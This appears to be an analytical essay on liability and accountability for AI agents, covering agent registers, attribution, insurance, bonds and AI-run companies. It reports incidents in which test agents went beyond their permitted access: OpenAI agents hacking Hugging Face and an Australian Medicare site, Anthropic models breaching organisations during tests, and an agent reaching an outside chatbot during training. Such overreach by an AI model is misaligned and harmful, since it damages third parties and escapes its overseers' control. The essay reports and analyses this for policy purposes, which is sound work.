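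MeriTalk mentions no register of agents in its coverage of two Senate proposals from October. The AI Agent Accountability Act, as described in its article *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and developers liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to undergo independent audits and report loss of control over agents.

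### Estonia's plan

On 16 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal from his AI advisory council to create official digital identities for agents. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that people and companies could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed amount. An agent cannot identify itself or sign anything under Estonia's present system. It therefore has to use a person's entire digital identity, according to *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* in the Croatian technology magazine Bug.

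Michal said it must be clear who is "ultimately responsible" for an agent, but Bug reports that he did not explain how liability would work if an agent with its own identification code made a mistake. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* adds that he hadn't said when the system would start or how the government would enforce it. It was also unclear whether the system would cover agents used in Estonia, agents built by Estonian companies, or agents that handle Estonian data.

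*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that Estonia's plan extends the country's existing system for letting one person act for another and doesn't make agents legal persons. Ilves was giving his personal view, and he disagreed with newspapers that took the announcement to mean Estonia would give bots legal rights. A later ERR News report, *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, supports him. Agents would be able to act for people in government portals but would not receive personal identification codes, and those people would remain responsible for what the agents did.

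This sensibly answers whether the user can blame the agent, but not whether the user could recover the cost of a mistake from the vendor. If the shop's agent filed a wrong tax return, the portal could record that the agent was acting for the shop. But private orders don't go through a government portal, so the supplier would learn nothing from this system.

### New York's register of developers

New York law already requires a register of large AI developers, though not of individual agents. The Paypers (2026) reports that the state has opened a portal where large frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, takes effect the same day. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports on their models and report critical safety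 incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state may also act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

The supplier would learn very little from the register, because it lists companies that are already among the easiest in the industry to find. If the supplier knew which model the purchasing agent ran on, it might find the developer in the register, but the developer is the defendant it would have the most trouble holding liable. The shop would not be listed, and neither would the vendor unless it was also a large developer.

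That is a reasonable choice for a law about dangerous models, since a few companies train most of them. The duty to report incidents may help victims more than the register does, because a report can link a developer to a particular event. The duty would not help the supplier, though, because a batch of cancelled orders is very unlikely to count as a critical safety incident.

### Werbach's three tiers

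In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a register of agents modelled partly on company registration. A company does not legally exist until a registrar records it, and registration brings benefits such as limited liability, which protects the owners' other assets from the company's creditors. Werbach also draws on securities identifiers, the standard codes that buyers, banks and regulators use to identify the shares or bonds in a trade.

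Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would give it a defined legal status, though not necessarily personhood, and legal protections as an incentive to register. Full registration would also require a surety bond, which guarantees payment up to a set amount, and a contract, readable by both people and software, for resolving disputes. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain so that no single office would control it.

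If the shop chose basic registration, the supplier could take the agent's identifier to a court, which could presumably find out who had registered it. Full registration would also give the supplier a bond to claim against. But the shop might not register at all, because Werbach wants the system to grow through incentives without depending on government mandates.

The incentive could also leave some victims worse off. Suppose a large retailer ran the agent and could pay the whole $200,000. If registration limited the retailer's liability to a $50,000 bond, the supplier could recover $150,000 less. Werbach's safeguard is veil-piercing, which allows a court to disregard limited liability, normally because the owners have abused it. An accidental error by a well-run agent would probably not meet that test.

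| Scheme | What it registers | What triggers registration | What the supplier would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Companies and people that provide agents | Use of a large platform's interface for agents | The vendor's name, if the FTC disclosed it |
| Estonia (plan) | An agent's authority to act for someone | Use of government portals | Nothing about a private order |
| RAISE Act, New York (enacted) | Large frontier developers | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Perhaps the developer's name |
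| Werbach (academic proposal) | Each agent | The owner's choice | Probably who registered the agent |

### Should registration be compulsory?

A voluntary register mostly attracts companies that are easy to find anyway. Compulsory registration can also reach a deployer that would rather stay hidden but has a business to lose. Failure to register is easier to prove than negligence, since the regulator only has to show that somebody ran an unregistered agent. A regulator can also cancel a registration before the courts decide who was at fault.

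Registration would burden small users most. Under Warner's draft, someone who writes a program to reorder cat food from a large marketplace counts as a provider and has to register with a federal agency. Letting people register by declaration keeps the paperwork light, and Congress could exempt people who run an agent for themselves and spend only small amounts. Larger companies would also pay for certification, because it brings a presumption of compliance and they would find it hard to compete without it.

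A register of providers reveals much less about ordinary people than a register of every agent and its principal would. But the privacy rules in Warner's draft could deprive victims of evidence. The draft requires an agent to keep a real-time record of what it does, but lets the user tell it to delete entries. The shop could erase the record of the cancellations before the supplier's lawyers asked for it, unless another law already required the shop to preserve evidence.

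Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, worries about the FTC running the register. She thinks the registration requirement may assume more independence than the agency now has, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president can fire members of independent agencies. An administration could use the register to keep companies it disliked off the largest platforms. Independent certification bodies would reduce this risk only a little, because the FTC decides which bodies to recognise and can deregister providers they have approved.

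Biometric Update warns that large technology companies could also abuse the system by using security concerns as a pretext for excluding rivals' agents. Warner's draft requires a platform to publish its security standards, explain each refusal and report it to the FTC. The agent's provider then has 14 days to fix the problem, after which it can appeal. But the FTC can overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary or unsupported by the platform's own submission, and a small company might run out of money while waiting. Even so, the draft would probably help small providers, because platforms can currently exclude agents without giving reasons.

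Criminals will not register, or will do so under false names. This is a strong reason not to rely on a register to prevent crime, but a register can still help in most disputes, which will involve a legitimate business whose agent made a mistake. If ordinary agents carry proof of registration, a bank can also be more cautious with agents that lack it, provided it can tell them from human customers.

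FTC registration also would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, because they were not using any platform's official interface. It would have added little after the break-in, because OpenAI identified itself. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, thinks the incident shows why registration is relevant.

Goodman's most serious objection is that some of the technology the bill needs does not exist. Nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted as it did, and when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Without such records, a regulator would struggle to tell a disloyal agent from one that had misunderstood its user. Goodman thinks the bill could still work if government can advance the technology, for example by supporting independent auditing and technical standards.

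Her objection applies much more to the duty of loyalty than to the register. A company can enter its name and address today, and software can already log that an agent cancelled an order, even if nobody can explain why it did. Congress could require registration and records of actions first, and delay the duties that depend on understanding an agent's reasons until auditors can check them.

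## Tracing an agent's act to a legal person after harm

Software can log that an agent cancelled an order, but after a loss somebody has to find the log and connect it to a company or a person. Several businesses usually each hold part of the evidence, and some would rather not hand it over.

### Four sets of records

In the invented case, the supplier knows whose orders disappeared. It may still have to prove that the shop's software cancelled them, because the shop could deny it and blame an impostor. Suppose that the vendor runs the purchasing agent for the shop on rented cloud servers. The supplier's investigator then needs records from four places:

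| Who holds the record | What it shows | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, as victim | A message from a certain network address cancelled 312 orders at 14:02:07 | Nobody knows which companies to ask |
| The cloud company, as host | The vendor was renting the machine at that address | The trail stops at the cloud company, which has thousands of customers |
| The vendor, which operates the agent | A sub-agent was running on that machine, and the shop's purchasing agent had started it at 13:58 | The trail stops at the vendor, which runs agents for 900 customers |
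| The developer, as model provider | What the model received through the vendor's account and what it produced | The supplier can still reach the shop, but may not learn why the sub-agent cancelled the orders |

Only the vendor's record of who started the sub-agent links it to the shop. Without it, the investigator could look for customers whose agents were running at 14:02, which might narrow the 900 customers to 30. The supplier could then check which of the 30 buys from it. A business that had no dealings with any of the 30, such as the victim of a break-in, could not narrow the list that way.

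The record should also include the instruction that the sub-agent received. If the purchasing agent told the sub-agent to remove duplicates and it cancelled genuine orders, the vendor's design looks like the problem. If the employee had typed "cancel anything that is late", the shop looks more responsible.

The four sets of records are hard to match by timestamp. If the supplier's clock is 40 seconds fast and the vendor's agents send 50 messages a second, about 2,000 messages could separate the true time from the recorded one. The vendor could avoid this by giving each task a reference number and attaching it to every sub-agent and outgoing message. A signed agent ID would show that nobody had forged the number.

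Chains that run through several companies are harder to trace. Suppose each handover from one agent to the next has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, and that the losses are unrelated. An investigator could follow a chain of five handovers about 77% of the time, but a chain of 20 only about 36%. If every message also carried a reference to the original principal, the investigator could still identify the shop when one company's log was missing, but might not be able to tell which company's agent made the mistake.

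Companies also delete records, because storage costs money and old logs are a privacy risk. If the cloud company deletes its logs after 30 days and the supplier's lawyers ask for them on day 45, the vendor's name may be gone. Lawmakers who want traceable agents therefore need to set a minimum period for keeping records, and victims need a quick way to have those records preserved.

### Hugging Face

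The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of attribution because the victim kept excellent records. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, which ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and had told law enforcement, but it still did not know which model, let alone which company, was behind the attack.

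Hugging Face used AI to work through the log in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Many victims don't have the staff or computers to do this.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later OpenAI found suspicious activity on its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. OpenAI discovered that the attacker was its own software when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials because the attacker had used them.

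OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and four days after the victim went public. It did so by accident, while trying to clean up what it thought was a different problem. Each company held half of the evidence, and the list of credentials made it possible to match the two halves.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner, but records are of little use if nobody with authority understands them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the activity to a particular test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July another alert led them to evidence that agents had compromised an internal system, but the leaders of incident response didn't grasp how much the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*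 (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI had also given many of its test agents the same credential for an internal service, so a log entry that showed only this credential did not identify which agent had acted. This had little effect on legal responsibility because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. On a vendor's platform where 900 customers' agents shared one login, however, such an entry would not identify the responsible customer. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research jobs in early July.

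OpenAI also decided which of its records outsiders would examine. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June, which bear most directly on whether OpenAI was careless. A court or regulator with the power to demand documents would not have to accept such a limit.

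By December 2026 no court had ruled on OpenAI's liability. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued in September, asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. It seeks an injunction and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that California's suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

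### Medicare

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Australia's government had not noticed the break-in when OpenAI wrote to report it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

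TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI found the incident on 11 August and notified the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. The discovery came 54 days after the agent's access, during a review of billions of past test and training runs, which may explain part of the delay. OpenAI attributed the further 30 days before the notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

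OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Parliament, found that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

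OpenAI easily connected the act to a legal person once it looked, because its own records showed both the agent and the website. But the victim could not have started a claim, since it didn't know anything had happened. If the government had kept its website logs for only 60 days, it would have had no logs left to compare with OpenAI's account.

The legal consequences in Australia have been slight. A taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, but the federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, which seems too confident because ITPro notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions. The difficulty may lie in proving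 that a person intended this one. California's complaint also cites the access to Australian government websites, so an American court may consider it before an Australian one.

### A duty to report

AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to tell a victim. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian Parliament in October and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of the badly configured tests in which they occurred.

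On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would make AI companies report such incidents. The recommendation behind the announcement is more cautious, saying only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it. It is also considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Nobody has said what the reporting deadline would be, but companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties.

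A reporting deadline would have helped only partly in the Medicare case. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the limit New York will apply to critical safety incidents, the government would have heard by 14 August. That is 27 days sooner than it did, but still 57 days after the access. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look hard for problems. It would work better alongside a duty to search agents' logs regularly, or if it ran from when a competent company would have found the problem.

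Faster detection is possible. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

A victim needs a report that gives the time of each act, the network addresses involved and any reference numbers, so that it can search its own logs. The report also needs to arrive somewhere that staff check. Businesses may be in the same position as the Australian government. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and promised to keep notifying service owners directly.

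Companies publicly disclose only part of what they know. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, by the time the state sued, OpenAI had disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents to the public but more than 80 to investigators. Not all of these were successful attacks, and many may have harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI says it notified affected organisations. Still, a regulator that received every report could compare them with unexplained break-ins, which victims cannot do from a partial public list.

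### When the operator stays silent

All these agents ran on the computers of well-known laboratories that searched their records and admitted what they found. Hugging Face had an unusually complete log but learned who was responsible only when OpenAI called, which a criminal running the same agents would not have done.

Investigators would then have to trace the agents through the companies that hosted them. Hugging Face described the attack as coming from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, so a cloud company's records of who rented which servers and when might be the best remaining evidence. If the criminal rented servers under a false name, those records would not identify them. If the agents ran on an open-weight model on the criminal's own machines, there would be no model provider to ask either.

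Police might still trace an agent's act to a legal person through payment records or a careless mistake. We can't tell from the Hugging Face case how likely that is, because OpenAI identified itself four days after the victim's announcement, leaving police very little time to investigate.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because an attack is counted as an AI incident only after somebody works out that an agent was involved. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Medicare incident, the Australian government might still not know that anyone had opened its files.

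## Making sure a claim is paid: insurance, bonds and companies run by agents

After the supplier traces the cancelled orders to the shop, it still has to collect the $200,000 it lost, and the shop can pay only $20,000. The shop's lack of money also makes the mistake more likely.

### Why the shop skips a check worth paying for

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 4% chance each year of wrongly cancelling the supplier's orders. For $3,000 a year, the shop could have an employee check large cancellations, which would cut the chance to 1% and the expected annual loss from $8,000 to $2,000. A shop that had to pay for the whole loss would introduce the check, because it would prevent $6,000 of expected harm for $3,000.

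This shop can never lose more than $20,000. The check would cost $3,000 and cut the shop's own expected payout from $800 to $200, saving it only $600, so the shop skips the check.

In general, let *c* be the cost of care, *H* the harm, and *A* the assets a court can reach, where *A* is less than *H*. Care reduces the chance of harm from *p*₀ to *p*₁. It is worth taking if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H*

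but under strict liability a firm that considers only its own costs takes care if

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*A*

Whenever *c* falls between the two amounts, the firm skips a precaution that would have been worth its cost. Here, $3,000 divided by 3% is $100,000, so a shop with less than $100,000 to lose will skip the check.

A negligence rule changes the result only slightly. A careful shop would owe nothing, so the check would save it the full $800, and the threshold would fall to $75,000. In his 1986 analysis of this problem, the economist Steven Shavell also showed that judgment-proof firms engage in too much risky activity. A shop that gained $1,000 a year from the agent would keep using it unchecked, even though the agent caused $8,000 of expected harm.

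AI agents probably make the problem more common, because a business with very few assets can now place or cancel orders on a scale that used to require a large staff.

### How compulsory insurance helps

Suppose the law requires the shop to carry $200,000 of liability insurance. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $8,000 a year without the check and $2,000 with it. The shop now saves $6,000 by spending $3,000, so it introduces the check. If something still goes wrong, the supplier gets paid in full. If the agent isn't worth the $5,000 a year that the premium and the check cost together, the shop will stop using it, which is also the right result.

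The insurance has to be compulsory because the shop wouldn't buy it otherwise. Without insurance, the shop's expected cost is only $800 a year, and most of the benefit of a policy would go to the supplier. Lawmakers could copy Britain's rule for self-driving cars and make the insurer pay the victim before anyone argues about fault.

The incentive disappears if the insurer can't tell which shops check their cancellations. It then has to charge every shop the same, so no shop gains by paying for a check. The insurer will expect this and charge $8,000. Suppliers still get paid, but mistakes remain four times as common as they need to be. Insurers often deal with this by making customers pay the first part of each loss, but that wouldn't work here because the shop has only $20,000 and would need to bear $100,000 of the loss before the check became worthwhile.

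An insurer may find it easier to check how careful a policyholder is with software than with many other risks. It can't watch a driver all day, but it could require the shop to use a setting that makes large cancellations subject to human approval, and get an alert if the shop turns it off. The insurer would have more trouble judging the vendor's latest update, which might suddenly change the agent's error rate.

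Insurance can also fail when many customers suffer losses together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 careful shops, each with an independent 1% chance of a $200,000 loss in a given year. It expects about ten claims a year, costing $2 million, which matches its premiums. Twenty claims would be very unlikely.

Now suppose that all 1,000 shops use the same agent, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every copy cancel orders. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but a year with that update costs $200 million. If the insurer has $20 million, each supplier gets $20,000, the same amount the uninsured shop could have paid. Insurers can pass some of this risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but reinsurers may cover many firms that depend on the same few models.

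### What insurers have offered and excluded

Some insurers began selling cover for AI failures while others were removing AI from their ordinary policies. In spring 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported that the policy would pay when an AI tool performed worse than the insurer had expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The supplier might get nothing from such a policy if the purchasing agent was as reliable as ever and the cancellation was one of its usual rare mistakes.

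The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance with a safety standard for agents and independent audits against that standard. This is a sensible way to check how much care a policyholder takes, although an audit only shows how an agent behaved when the auditors tested it.

Other insurers have instead sought to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that protect companies' directors and professional services. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at that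 time to use its exclusions.

They seem to worry most about simultaneous losses. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

Even without an exclusion, the shop's general liability policy would probably not cover the supplier's lost sales. Such policies mainly cover injury, damage to property and certain other wrongs such as defamation. A law that only required deployers to have insurance could therefore leave the supplier uncompensated. The law would have to specify which losses the policy must cover, and lawmakers would need to know that insurers were willing to sell that cover.

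### Bonds, the digital peculium and compensation funds

Werbach would require a surety bond for full registration. Bonds suit losses with a predictable maximum. A third company, the surety, issues the bond and, unlike an insurer, can claim back from its customer whatever it pays to victims. With a $50,000 bond, the supplier would receive $50,000 from the surety, which would then seek repayment from the shop. The shop still has only $20,000 to lose, so the pressure to take care has to come from the surety's fee or its refusal to issue the bond.

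A "digital peculium" is a fund attached to an agent. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo took the idea from Roman law. Roman slaves could not own property, but a master could let a slave trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*. People who contracted with the slave could sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund plus any benefit the master had received from the deal. If the master had authorised the contract, he was liable in full. This let a master delegate business without risking everything he owned, and gave the slave's trading partners something to claim against.

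Roman law ordinarily let a master deduct what his slave owed him before other creditors were paid. A deployer might abuse a similar rule by claiming that the agent's fund owed it money. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the fund to pay outside creditors first.

If the shop put $15,000 into such a fund and owed nothing beyond it, the supplier would receive $5,000 less than under ordinary liability. If the shop ran 40 copies of the agent and each harmed a different supplier, an equal split of the fund would give each supplier only $375. To prevent this, each copy would need its own money, or a bank would have to reserve part of the fund before each transaction.

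A compensation fund would pay victims of AI agents, as the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays hit-and-run victims. Only this arrangement could reliably help when nobody can identify the agent's owner. But if every deployer pays the same levy, no deployer saves anything by being careful. The fund could charge companies with bad records more, or recover the money from any responsible party that investigators later find. The European Parliament suggested both compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund for robots in a non-binding 2017 resolution.

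| Arrangement in the invented case | What the supplier receives | The shop's incentive to take care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for $200,000 | $200,000 | A lower premium | Insurers may not observe care, or may face too many claims at once |
| Surety bond for $50,000 | $50,000, plus perhaps part of the shop's assets | A lower fee, or getting a bond at all | The bond covers only a quarter of the loss |
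| Digital peculium of $15,000 | $15,000 | Keeping the fund | Copies and earlier claims can exhaust it |
| Industry compensation fund | Up to the fund's limit | None, if every firm pays the same | Careful firms pay for careless ones |

For the shop, compulsory insurance looks best, with a compensation fund for victims of agents that have no insurer or no known owner. Argentina's Congress has a bill, the *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, whose purposes include effective compensation of victims, according to the Chamber of Deputies' record.

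### The A-corp

A more ambitious proposal would put the agent in charge of a company with its own money. Arbel and colleagues call this an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a sale of the company takes effect only when someone records it publicly.

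The AI manager holds a cryptographic key that controls the company's assets, and can give other agents narrower permissions and withdraw them. Any act that carries the company's credentials counts as the company's own. The company can't escape liability by arguing that a sub-agent exceeded its instructions, because the law doesn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor.

If the shop put its purchasing agent in an A-corp, the supplier's contract would be with that company. The register would name the shop as the company's owner, which would establish thin identity. Arbel and colleagues make a much bolder claim about thick identity, which is that the company's money would give its agents a reason to police one another and so make a shifting collection of copies behave like a single agent.

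The argument is that an agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue almost any goal. If a careless copy cancels the supplier's orders, a court can take the company's money, which leaves less for every agent that depends on it. The manager therefore has a reason to test new copies, restrict their permissions and check their work. It would give full control only to agents it was confident shared its goals. If it chose badly, the agents would waste the money or work against one another until the company could no longer pay to run them. Over time, the companies that survived would be those with effective internal controls.

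The same pressure might discourage an agent from secretly copying itself outside the company. The copy would have no money of its own, and anything the agent gave it would leave the agent with less. Arbel and colleagues add that sellers of computing power would have a reason to prefer customers they could sue.

This could work for long-running agents that plan ahead and respond to the threat of losing money. The argument is weaker for an agent that finishes its task within days, because a lawsuit may not come until the next year. Identical copies of an agent may also be bad at policing one another, because they share the same flaws. Competition removes badly run companies only after they have lost money, including other people's money.

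An A-corp's owners would normally have limited liability, which could also make it harder to ensure that claims are paid. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability. They argue that it would encourage people to use A-corps, and that punishing owners who could not have prevented a harm deters nothing. They would consider unlimited liability if it proved necessary. They also doubt that voluntary use will be enough, and would eventually require public-facing agents to act through A-corps. Businesses that failed to check an agent's credentials might share liability for what it did.

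The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful to criminals. Requiring companies to disclose their owners is the best answer to his argument, but it works only if criminals can't register a company in a country without that requirement.

### Argentina's bill

Argentine law currently requires a company's members to be humans or organisations that humans represent, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents.

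The government's published draft lets an AI run a company, but the company still needs members to set it up and fund it. Under Article 1 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), a company exists when one or more persons commit to contribute to a lawful activity, share in its benefits and bear its losses.

Article 14 of the bill requires an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm that its agents cause. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and his co-authors approve of that rule but object that the bill doesn't provide a register of agents, digital keys or disclosure of the real owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company to sue. They are promoting a rival design, but their criticism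 seems fair, because a label on the company helps the supplier only if it already knows which company it dealt with.

A separate proposal in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, appears to recognise this gap. The summary of *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* lists automated companies alongside identification of their real owners, human responsibility and safeguards for third parties.

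### Delaware's draft

Delaware's proposal is more cautious. Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news organisation, reported in June that a state committee had proposed a testing ground in which AI agents could run whole businesses. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member.

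The testing programme would last 30 months, and each test no more than 24. Only organisations formed under Delaware law could apply. They would have to keep records for at least two years after leaving the programme, plan for any obligations that outlasted the test, and show that they could switch the agent off. A state committee could exempt them from specified laws and licensing rules, but not from Delaware's criminal and consumer-protection laws. The state could order an AIC to dissolve if it had reasonable grounds to think that the AIC's owner was breaking the law.

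Before dealing with another business, the AIC would have to give its owner's name and contact details, its registration number and the date the test was due to end. It would also have to explain that its owner had liability protection. The draft permits tests only with counterparties, which it defines as organisations, so an AIC apparently could not sell to consumers during a test.

The supplier would know from the start who owned the agent, but it would have to bring any dispute over the orders in Delaware's Court of Chancery. This could be expensive for a small supplier based elsewhere.

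The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. An AIC could try to rebut this presumption, but it couldn't defeat a claim merely by pointing out that no human wanted the harm. The rule would not determine how federal courts apply the federal anti-hacking statute.

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due, and it must have enough capital for what it does. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash. Money pledged as collateral doesn't count as cash. Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

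Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the public case for AI-run companies with John Nay, who heads the AI company Norm Ai. As Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall, Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevented an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. If he is right, people could use an ordinary company for this even if states refused to create a new kind. That company might give its agent similar control without making any of the disclosures in Delaware's draft.

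### The dispute over legal personhood

Many people object to giving AI any legal personality. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states that "AI systems must not be granted legal personhood" and opposes designing AI systems that would deserve it.

Three American states have adopted similar rules. Laws passed in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 deny legal personhood to AI, animals and natural features such as rivers. These laws would not necessarily prevent an A-corp from operating, because the legal person is the company, which its human owners could already create, and the AI systems inside it have no legal identity of their own. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would affect A-corps more directly, because it would also bar AI systems from serving as company managers.

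The distinction is less clear in Delaware's draft, where "person" includes an AI agent when the term refers to a company's manager. This wording seems to be a drafting device that lets the agent do a manager's job. But a court in a state that refuses to recognise AI personhood might have to decide whether to accept a contract that such a manager signed.

Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can separate, rather than as all or nothing. The law could allow an agent to be sued and to make contracts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it was conscious. They point out that New Zealand gave legal personality to the Whanganui River in 2017 without claiming that the river was conscious. They are right about what the law can do, but this doesn't show that an agent needs any of these rights or responsibilities.

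Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy agents. According to Arbel and colleagues, Desai and Riedl's 2025 paper, *Responsible AI Agents*, argues that existing technical and commercial systems already restrict much of what a badly behaved agent could do. That view works well in the invented case, because the shop's agent depends on accounts that the shop, the vendor and other companies can close, and the supplier knows whom to sue. It is less reassuring when an agent's principal is dead or hidden. But an A-corp also needs a known human owner, so it has little advantage over Desai and Riedl's approach in those cases.

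Hadfield and colleagues see one practical benefit in giving agents legal personhood, because businesses might hesitate to deal with an agent that runs a company if they couldn't sue for breach of contract. But they also note that existing tort, property and company law can hold people accountable without giving agents rights, and warn that people might offload their liability onto an agent.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised Argentina's plan for a broader reason: corporate personhood could give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and his co-authors reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosure and revocable credentials would keep them under control. This answers part of Harari's objection, but although a register would reveal who owned an AI-run company that bought political advertising, it wouldn't by itself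 limit how much the company could buy.

### Hiding behind an empty company

The Pro-Human AI Declaration also says that AI must not act as a "liability shield" for those who deploy it. This is a more serious objection to the A-corp than the one about personhood, because it applies even if the law never treats the AI as a person.

Suppose a retailer with $5 million uses the same purchasing agent as the shop. It can pay for the whole loss, so it spends $3,000 a year on the check and expects to pay $2,000 a year in claims. It then moves the agent into a company that holds only $20,000. If limited liability holds, the deployer is now judgment-proof, and the retailer can drop the check and expect to lose $800 a year. Its total annual cost falls from $5,000 to $800, while its suppliers bear $7,200 a year in expected losses that nobody will repay.

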